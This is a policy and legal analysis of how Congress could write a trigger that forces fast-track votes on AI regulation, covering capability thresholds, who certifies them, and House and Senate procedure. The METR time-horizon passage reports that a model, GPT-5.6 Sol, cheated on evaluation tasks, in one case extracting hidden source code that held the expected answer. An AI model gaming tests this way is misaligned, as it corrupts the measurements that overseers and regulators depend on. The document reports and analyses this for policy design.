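The table applies seven possible thresholds to real events. It has no row for economic effects because the events took place in training, testing or research and would not have shown up in employment figures.

| Threshold | First event that tests it | Did the event clearly cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | GPT-4, March 2023 | Yes, but many models followed |
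| METR horizon above 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | On the best estimate, yes |
| METR horizon above 24 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No clear answer |
| ARC-AGI-3 score above 80% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Depends on the software around the model |
| OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber | GPT-6 Astra, September 1, 2026 | Yes |
| AI leads 25% of a developer's AI research | Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes, by the company's own rating |
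| AI doubles a developer's pace of progress | Anthropic, July to November 2026 | Experts disagree |

**Compute.** GPT-4's training is estimated to have taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above that threshold by the end of 2024, and no known model above 10<sup>26</sup>. A fast track triggered at 10<sup>25</sup> would have required a long series of votes if every model counted, or a single vote in 2023 if only the first did. The threshold marks a class of models, and the EU uses it to decide which developers have continuing duties, such as evaluating their models and monitoring incidents.

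A statute could start the clock when a model's time horizon passes eight hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon chart on February 20, 2026, with a first estimate of about 14.5 hours and a 95% confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine reported. On March 3, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026) and reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. Both estimates are above eight hours, but the original interval started below it. If the statute accepted a best estimate, the clock would have started on February 20. If it required 95% confidence, Congress would have had to wait for a later model.

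The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's explanation of its method gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 34 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A certifier may therefore be unable to compare a new model with an old one on the same tasks.

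A 24-hour threshold falls inside both of the intervals METR (2026) published for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The estimate depends on how cheating is counted, and this model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model the group had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

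METR considers none of these figures robust, and it had warned since May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likewise places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Opus 4.6. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgment, and a statute that named only the 24-hour threshold would not take it into account. If the statute used the usual scoring rule, a model's cheating would also lower its score and make a vote less likely, even though cheating ought to worry a regulator.

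**ARC-AGI-3** tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The Next Web took a similar view in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

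The standard harness is the better choice for ranking models, but the case for using it in a law about danger is weaker, because anyone who misused a model would use the best tools available. The choice of harness matters only if the threshold falls between the two scores, and a 50% threshold would have produced the same result with either. But it is hard to see why success at puzzles should trigger a vote on AI regulation at all, since the test has no direct link to any particular harm.

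On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. A trigger tied to the confirmed rating would have been clear, but it would have left Congress only two days to vote before release. A trigger tied to the August warning would have given Congress 27 days. The earlier date seems better to me only if interim authority is light, since "cannot rule out" is a low standard for stopping a product.

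**Research automation.** In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A trigger set at 25% of the work would have started the clock, even though the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress and a trigger set at twice the earlier pace would not have been met.

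Newer evidence has made the second answer less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A law triggered by a doubling of staff productivity would therefore have taken effect well before one triggered by a doubling of the pace of progress.

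Anthropic's own policy contains a threshold close to the one in the table. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. The review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

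Public models alone would not have shown whether progress had accelerated. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, one could still see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. In August, Fist and colleagues noted that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. A trigger for research automation therefore needs access to internal systems, and outsiders may struggle to check the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, and promised the company's own analysis.

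### Combining several measures

A composite trigger uses more than one measure. Suppose Congress had chosen three conditions: a METR horizon above eight hours, a Critical rating from OpenAI or an equivalent rating from another developer, and AI leading a quarter of a developer's AI research. If the law had required only one of them, the clock would have started on February 20, 2026, with Opus 4.6. Requiring two would have started it on September 1, with Astra's rating. Requiring all three would have started it on September 17, when Anthropic disclosed its 26% figure, two weeks after Astra's release began.

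Requiring only one condition makes the law less likely to miss an event, but the least reliable measure can cause a false alarm by itself. Requiring all three lets a developer avoid the trigger by keeping one figure down. Requiring two of the three looks like the best compromise on this evidence, because the law could still work when one measure failed, as METR's did with Sol.

However, the three conditions involve two companies. Combining them makes sense if Congress wants to respond to the state of the technology. It is harder to defend if certification gives an agency power over one developer, because that developer could face restrictions based on a competitor's results. Counting OpenAI alone would still give a date of September 1, provided the certifier accepted that Sol had passed the eight-hour threshold. All three of METR's estimates for Sol were above eight hours, but the interval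 around the lowest estimate extended down to five.

This exercise also looks easier in hindsight. Bengio and colleagues say that in early 2025 AI agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks that took a person less than ten minutes. Someone drafting a trigger then might have thought one hour a dramatic threshold and forced a vote long before most members saw a reason for one.

### Graded triggers

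Congress could also set a different consequence for each level of ability. In one version, a developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training would have to register and accept testing. If a model reached an eight-hour horizon, committees would have to hold hearings and publish a draft joint resolution. A Critical rating would start the voting deadlines.

Under that design, committees would have started work on February 20, 2026, and had 193 days before OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating. That lead time partly answers the worry that a fast-track resolution would get too little scrutiny. The design also makes mistakes at the lower levels less serious, since a false alarm would lead only to a few hearings.

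The levels have to be far enough apart to leave time for that work. METR's original chart had horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America, and at that rate a move from 8 hours to 24 takes a little over six months. But equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so levels at 8 and 24 hours should suffer less from this problem, if the tests can measure horizons that long.

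A model might also skip a level, so the statute should let the highest level take effect even if a lower one was never triggered. Otherwise, a developer whose model improved suddenly could argue that Congress had missed a required step.

### Keeping a threshold current

Any number written into a statute will become outdated. If Congress had adopted METR's horizon in January 2026, it would have faced a correction in March, a 16-hour limit on reliable measurement in May, the dispute over cheating in June and a new set of tasks in November. Amending the law four times in a year would defeat the purpose of legislating in advance.

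One solution is to let an agency change the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update its threshold starting in 2027. In the US federal government, Khan notes, changes to binding rules require public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned explanation. Those steps make it harder for companies to capture the process, but they take time. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

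A threshold can also adjust as training becomes more efficient. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. This would have covered many of the capable models that efficient training keeps below a fixed compute threshold. But no known model had been trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2024, so regulators would have had no known model to compare new systems with.

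It may be most practical for Congress to describe the ability in the statute and let the certifier maintain a list of tests for it. A description such as "able to carry out most of a developer's AI research without human direction" would outlast any particular benchmark. Congress could let the certifier replace tests that had stopped working but bar it from raising the required level of ability, which it might otherwise do quietly under pressure from industry.

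The certifier would also have to publish the scoring method before testing a model. Sol would then have fallen short of 24 hours under METR's usual rule, and Astra would have fallen short of 80% under ARC Prize's standard harness. Those answers would have been clear but possibly wrong, since Astra solved nearly every puzzle with OpenAI's tools. A statute could let the certifier depart from the published method if it gave written reasons, but the start of the clock would then depend more on the certifier's judgment.

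## Deciding who certifies that the event has happened

No test available in 2026 gives a result that everyone accepts, so a trigger also depends on who judges the results. A good certifier must be able to examine unreleased models, understand the tests, and be willing to announce a result that the developer or the President does not want. None of the candidates clearly meets all of these conditions. The Constitution also limits whom Congress can choose, and the limits are stricter if the certifier's finding restricts a company than if it only starts a vote.

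### Officials who answer to the President

The President has the widest access to evidence, including classified intelligence, and Congress can clearly authorize the President by statute to certify the event. But certification would lead both to a vote in Congress and to new powers for an agency that the President controls. A President who opposed AI regulation could prevent the vote by never certifying, while one who wanted leverage over a particular company might certify on weak evidence. Courts would rarely correct either abuse, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for most lawsuits against federal decisions, does not cover the President's own acts.

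A cabinet secretary would usually share the President's aims but would have to give reasons that a court could examine. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, would give this job to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could restrict a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding would have to be in writing, state its factual basis and, if the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, include an assessment using them. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement, and so could decline to act even if that technical official concluded that a model was dangerous.

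CAISI has more of the relevant skill than most federal offices, and it already evaluates some models before release in partnership with developers. Because it depends on their cooperation, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also has no regulatory authority, as Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out. He would have CAISI supply the testing methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have established CAISI by statute, with a director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce. A statute would make the office harder to abolish, but its director would still work for the Secretary.

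Congress's standard way of making such an official independent used to be to let the President fire them only for a good reason. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, the five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the firings six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the protection.

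The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. That power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies in federal court. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice. The majority replied that agencies protected from the President tend to become more dependent on Congress, so they are not free from politics. For the same reason, an independent AI certifier might not be neutral.

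Dozens of agencies have removal protections like the FTC's, which now look weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI board would lack.

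Congress might instead name a career scientist as certifier and rely on civil service protections against arbitrary dismissal. The Court did not rule on those protections. A legal expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found it notable that the majority mentioned no exception for them, though she added that other precedents still protect federal workers. A trigger that depended on a career official's job security would therefore rest on unsettled law.

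Protecting the certifier from removal could also leave Congress worse off than it expected. When the Supreme Court has found a removal restriction unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that restriction and kept the rest of the statute. The certifier would then keep all its powers, but the President could fire it at will. To avoid this, a drafter could name another body to take over if a court struck down the protection.

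The Congressional Research Service lists milder tools that remain lawful after the ruling, including Senate confirmation, quorums (a minimum number of members for a decision) and supermajority votes. Senate confirmation would help, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without it. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating this important position in a single line of its definitions. Quorums and supermajorities suit a trigger less well because they restrain an agency that is too eager to act, and a certifier is more likely to fail by doing nothing. A President who disliked the trigger could leave seats on a board empty until it lost its quorum.

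### Certifiers who answer to Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot fire them. GAO is used to publishing findings that the current administration does not welcome. It has science and technology staff, but they do not usually test frontier models, so GAO would need help from CAISI or outside laboratories.

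The legal obstacle is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If a forecast exceeded the limit, the Comptroller General reviewed estimates from the President's and Congress's budget offices and reported what cuts the law required. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not decide the cuts because Congress could remove him by joint resolution. It reasoned that deciding what the statute required meant executing the law, and that Congress may not control the person who executes it.

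If a finding only started a vote, no company or agency would have to obey it, and Congress would take the next step itself. *Slaughter* gives some support for treating such a finding differently from a binding one. In that case, the Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and it quoted *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) on investigative powers that merely help Congress legislate. The 1985 act also had a fallback in case a court rejected the Comptroller General's role. A joint committee would put the cuts into a joint resolution, and both chambers would vote on it under fast-track rules. After *Bowsher*, Congress approved the first round of cuts by joint resolution.

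A challenger to the trigger could answer that GAO would still be interpreting a statute, which the Court in *Bowsher* called execution. *Slaughter* did not settle the point, because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. The argument for GAO still seems strong as long as the finding only starts the vote.

The argument would be much weaker if the same finding also gave an agency interim authority over a developer. The Comptroller General's report under the 1985 act did not cut any spending by itself either, but it was unlawful because the President had to carry it out. Congress could address this by requiring two separate findings, one from GAO to start the voting deadlines and one from the Secretary of Commerce to start the interim authority. However, a Secretary who disagreed with GAO could then leave a model on the market while Congress debated it.

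An expert panel could take GAO's role and bring more technical knowledge to it. In *Buckley*, the Court held that the Federal Election Commission could investigate and inform but could not enforce the law, because Congress had chosen most of its voting members. On that reasoning, party leaders in both chambers could each appoint members to an AI panel whose finding would trigger a vote.

Finding suitable panel members would be difficult because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own its stock or rely on it for research access. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that knew less about current systems. A less drastic rule would require members to step aside when their former employer's model is under review. The voting rule also matters, because a five-member panel that needed only two votes to certify would miss fewer events but raise more false alarms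 than one that needed three.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another possible certifier is the independent verification organization (IVO) proposed in the 2026 bills, a private body that the government would license to assess AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The developer would choose and hire its own IVO, which would report simultaneously to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. If a new ability or information made an earlier assurance wrong, the IVO would have seven days to file another report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

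The obvious criticism is that developers would choose their own verifiers. King argues that competition would reward good work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but a developer might also want a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings.

The bill addresses this mainly through the license, which an IVO would lose if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the license if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, even if the developer ignored them. GAO would also report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. These rules are sensible, but the threat of losing a license works only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke it. The bill also gives IVOs less reason to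 be careful by shielding them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

Another objection is that the government could do the work itself. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor, developed the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it and says it takes no corporate donations. She replies in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that money for CAISI would not be enough because the necessary tests do not exist yet. She argues that a market for verification would draw investment and talent into a field that now relies on a few small groups.

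Hadfield's argument is stronger for continuous oversight than for certification. Years of competition between verifiers may well produce better tests, but a trigger requires one credible answer about one model, and a verifier hired by the developer is poorly placed to give it.

The law on private power likewise allows a private body to gather facts and make recommendations if a public official makes the final decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a federal commission made the decision. The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telephone and internet subsidy fund that a private company helps to run.

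The FRONTIER Act fits that pattern, because an IVO would refer a danger to the Secretary, who would decide what to do. A law that automatically suspended a model on an IVO's report would be much easier to challenge. A report that only started a vote would regulate nobody, so the *Carter Coal* objection would have less force. Members of Congress might still dislike letting a private firm set their calendar. An IVO's report would work better as a formal warning that required a public certifier to respond.

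The developer can fill the same role. It has the best access and usually the most skill, but it would be judging its own product. A statute could require it to notify the certifier when its own tests reach the threshold, with penalties for hiding a result.

| Candidate | Access to unreleased models | Technical skill | Who has a hold over it | Likely bias | Most defensible role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
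| President | Wide, if the law compels it | Borrowed from agencies | Voters | Toward the administration's AI policy | Starting interim authority |
| Secretary of Commerce | Wide, if the law compels it | Borrowed from CAISI | President | Same as the President's | Starting interim authority |
| CAISI | Depends on developers' cooperation | High | Secretary | Toward keeping that cooperation | Testing and advice |
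| Expert panel | None without a new law | High, but few members lack ties to industry | Whoever appoints it | Depends on its members | Starting the vote |
| GAO | None without a new law | Limited | Congress | Toward caution in new fields | Starting the vote |
| Licensed verifier | Full, under the FRONTIER Act | Potentially high | The developer that hires it and the licensing office | Toward keeping its client | Formal warning |
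| Developer | Complete | High | Its owners | Toward denying the event | Formal warning |

### Deadlines and silence

A certifier without a deadline can block a trigger by waiting. The FRONTIER Act gives a private verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent danger but sets no date by which the Secretary must answer. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would require CAISI to test a model before release, but as Khan points out, the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of that requirement therefore depends on how many staff CAISI has.

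The right deadline for the certifier depends on how much evidence Congress wants. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might reach the Critical level for cyber. If that warning had started a 21-day deadline, the certifier would have had to answer by August 28, six days before the release. A finding made in three weeks would rest on less evidence than METR's, so the statute should specify how sure the certifier must be. "More likely than not" seems reasonable for starting a vote, since members can still reject the resolution.

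The statute must also cover the case where the official makes no finding. If silence counted as a finding that the event had not happened, an unwilling official could stop the process without explaining why. Silence could instead pass the decision to another body, such as GAO, or count as certification. Counting it as certification would be the strongest rule, and it is legally sound for the vote alone, because each chamber makes its own rules and can start its own deadlines on any date. Restricting a company because an official had missed a deadline would be much harder to justify. Silence should therefore trigger the vote, but interim authority should require an actual finding.

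An official could still meet the deadline by denying, without explanation, that the event had happened. The statute could require the official to publish the test results and explain any denial in writing. It could also require a signed statement every three months that no known model had crossed the threshold. The signature would identify who was responsible for a wrong statement, although the requirement would also encourage officials to write vague ones.

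### Access, secrecy and disagreement

These rules would help only if the certifier could see the model. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusal. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on what it saw. A trigger could copy these terms, but it should cover more companies. King notes that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still be exempt from the IVO requirement because it had little revenue.

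Giving GAO or a congressional panel its own power to inspect companies would be legally riskier, because *Slaughter* counted the FTC's investigations and in-house enforcement among its executive powers. Commerce could instead collect the evidence and share it, and a committee could issue a subpoena if Commerce refused. If a developer blocked the tests altogether, the statute could let the certifier treat the refusal as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

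Outsiders can't easily check a certification based on classified evidence. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access, citing national security. Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic disputed the danger and said it had seen almost none of the evidence. Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, but neither the company nor the public could check them. Khan adds that agencies lack workable arrangements for clearances and data sharing when they use intelligence to evaluate models.

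The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary's notices to Congress to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex where necessary. For a certification, the unclassified part should at least state the threshold, the result and the certifier's confidence in it. Otherwise members would have to debate a resolution in public without being able to say what prompted it.

A dissent procedure would help if a Secretary overruled the scientists. The head of CAISI could send a written dissent directly to the committees, and that dissent could trigger hearings or even the vote. After *Slaughter*, the President might well be able to fire the head of CAISI the next day, but Congress would already have the dissent. Administrations of both parties have objected to laws that let subordinates report to Congress without clearance, so this provision would probably face a challenge.

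Courts would be of limited use to either side in a dispute about a certification that only started a vote. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review reports on closing military bases because the reports had no direct effect until the President acted. A court would probably reject a developer's challenge to a certification for the same reason. Members of Congress would also struggle to force a certification, since *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) makes it hard for individual members to sue over a loss of legislative power. Because a court might never order the official to answer, there is another reason for the law to state firmly what happens if the official says nothing.

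A finding that restricted a developer would need real court review. The FRONTIER Act would send challenges to a final order to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Keeping this finding separate from the one that triggers a vote in Congress would let a developer challenge the restrictions without delaying the vote.

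## Writing the fast track through the House and Senate

A certification changes nothing in Congress unless the statute also specifies which measure members take up and how it reaches a vote. These clauses usually fill a few pages, and a single gap can leave a committee chair, the Speaker or 41 senators able to block the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015) reviewed 54 sets of fast-track rules and found that only about a third would let majorities in both chambers move a measure through every stage on time. Even that count leaves out whether each chamber must take up the other's version.

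### From introduction to veto

About half of the 54 sets give the exact text of the measure, with a blank for whatever it approves or rejects. The *Disaster Declaration Transparency Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Colorado Democrats Michael Bennet and John Hickenlooper, does the same. It would let Congress overrule a President who refused a governor's request for a disaster declaration, if the refusal went against the Federal Emergency Management Agency's advice or rested on agency advice that broke with precedent. The fast track would cover only a one-sentence order to the President to declare a major disaster, with a blank for a description of the disaster.

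Disputes are more likely when a law defines the fast-tracked resolution loosely. A 1976 law on public lands lets Congress stop certain presidential recommendations with a resolution "indicating otherwise", without specifying what the resolution may contain. If an AI trigger used similar wording, the Speaker or the Senate's presiding officer might have to rule whether a resolution that also suspended state AI laws could skip the filibuster.

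Under the disaster bill, only the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, or members they choose, may introduce the measure, and they have 14 days from the President's written notice of the refusal. They have no duty to act, so if none of them introduces it, no vote takes place. The Trade Act of 1974 closes this gap by requiring the leaders to introduce bills that carry out trade agreements. An AI trigger could likewise require the leaders to introduce the measure on the first day of session after certification. It could also let any member introduce it if the leaders do not, since a court is unlikely to order a party leader to file a resolution.

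Another weakness of the disaster bill is that its 14-day clock starts only when the President sends a notice. The President must do so within 24 hours, but the bill has no fallback if the President sends nothing. An AI trigger could avoid this problem by starting the clock when the certifier publishes the finding.

Committees stop most measures by ignoring them. The disaster bill gives them two calendar days before automatic discharge. Many older statutes instead let members vote on whether to discharge the committee, which works just as well if a majority wants the measure but requires another vote. More than a quarter of the 54 sets provide neither. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a resolution against an arms sale gets priority in the House only after the committee reports it. Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which borrows its notice rule from arms sales, would need to check that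 the bill doesn't have the same gap. Such gaps are often deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* (2003) describes two trade bills whose drafters evidently wanted quick floor votes on resolutions their committees liked and the power to block the rest.

A measure can still sit on the calendar after it leaves committee. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 discharges committees automatically but lets the Speaker decide whether the House takes up the resolution. In the Senate, opponents can usually filibuster the motion to proceed, which is the motion to take up a measure. The disaster bill therefore bars debate on that motion and lets senators make it again if it fails.

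A majority could still vote down the motion to proceed, and members who did so could claim that they objected only to the timing. Most fast tracks therefore guarantee only a chance to vote on the measure. The Trade Act is stricter, requiring a final vote in each chamber by the fifteenth day of session after the committee reports the bill or is discharged from it. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on sending troops into combat, makes a reported resolution the chamber's pending business without any motion and requires a vote within three days. An AI trigger could combine that wording with automatic discharge, which the 1973 law lacks.

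The limit on debate replaces cloture. The disaster bill allows ten hours in the Senate, split between the two party leaders, and four in the House. It also bars senators from moving to postpone the resolution, turn to other business or send it back to committee, and it allows no debate on appeals against the presiding officer's rulings. If the limit covered only the resolution, opponents could prolong debate on those motions and appeals. The House needs this clause less because a majority there can end debate whenever it wants.

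Even after both chambers vote yes, the measure may not be ready for the President. If the House passes H.J.Res. 1 and the Senate passes an identical S.J.Res. 1, they have passed two separate resolutions, and one chamber must still pass the other's. Usually, the second chamber debates its own resolution and then holds the final vote on the one it has received. The disaster bill provides for this in the Senate. But if each chamber passed its own version before the other's arrived, the bill would not clearly guarantee a further vote in either. A simple remedy is to name one chamber's resolution as the one that both must pass.

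The disaster bill also limits Senate debate on a vetoed resolution to ten hours. The limit can save a few days, but it cannot change the result, because the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto is more than enough for cloture.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's new rule, shows how such clauses work when they are used often. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure. The agency must send each rule to both chambers and to GAO. Members then have 60 days to introduce a joint resolution, using wording set by the act. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can remove the resolution from the Senate committee by petition. Any senator can then move to take it up, and that motion cannot be debated. The Senate can debate the resolution itself for at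 most ten hours, cannot amend it, and can pass it by a simple majority.

The Senate has 60 days of session to act. If the resolution becomes law, the rule ends at once, and the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless a later law allows it.

The 30-signature requirement limits how many resolutions can take up Senate time. By May 2025, Republicans had introduced nearly 75 of these resolutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tracking the repeal of Biden regulations through the Congressional Review Act* (2025), and at ten hours each they could have filled months of Senate time. An AI trigger that certified one event a year would not need this limit. If each new model above a threshold could start the fast-track procedure, a signature requirement would be sensible, and 30 is low enough for either party to meet on its own.

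The act has no fast track for initial consideration in the House. House leaders have brought these resolutions up under special rules, the terms of debate that the Rules Committee writes for each measure. If the Senate passes a resolution first, the House holds it without sending it to committee, so members can't use a discharge petition to force a vote on it. They have to introduce their own version and petition for that one. An AI trigger copied word for word from the act would therefore let the Speaker decide whether the House votes.

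Special rules can also be unreliable even when the leaders want the measure. On September 1, 2026, House leaders lost five Republican votes on a routine rule and adopted it only because two Democrats voted yes (Roll Call, *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by*, 2026).

House leaders tend to prefer their own terms for considering a measure, even when a statute provides some. One scholar studied 27 resolutions of approval or disapproval that became available for House action under such laws. The House took up all 27, but only two under the statutory procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The statutes may still have helped, because leaders knew that members could otherwise force the House to consider the resolutions. The count does not show how many would have reached the floor anyway. For an AI trigger, the fast-track clause might work best as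 a threat that prompts House leaders to bring up the measure under their own special rule.

Congress has overturned 43 rules under the act: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022, and 23 in 2025–2026. Each group came in the first Congress after the White House changed parties, when the new President was glad to cancel a predecessor's rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists another 17 resolutions that Congress passed and Presidents vetoed, none of which took effect. The act has let Congress avoid a filibuster but not a veto, and a trigger would face the same limit whenever the President opposed regulating AI.

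A 2025 dispute over vehicle emissions exposed a different weakness. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant California waivers to set stricter standards for cars and trucks than federal law does. In early 2025, the Trump administration's EPA sent Congress three Biden-era waivers and classified them as rules. GAO had concluded that such waivers are orders, which the Congressional Review Act does not cover, and the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed. The Senate's Republican majority voted in May to use the fast track anyway. Congress passed all three resolutions, President Trump signed them in June, and California and other states sued.

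Republican leaders argued that once an agency has submitted an action as a rule, the Senate should decide what to do with it, and GAO should have no veto. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this broad reading breaks the law and unsettles decisions people had relied on. Besides the waivers, the administration packaged other Biden-era actions as rules so that Congress could overturn them, according to E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*.

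The resolution's fixed wording did not prevent the dispute, which was over what could go in the blank. In an AI trigger, the certification would fill the blank, and an administration could certify a doubtful event to get a vote without a filibuster. Courts would probably not step in, since most that have considered the Congressional Review Act's ban on judicial review read it broadly. A drafter can limit the damage by confining the resolution almost entirely to the certified event, so that wrongly certifying a model leads at worst to a narrow vote about that model.

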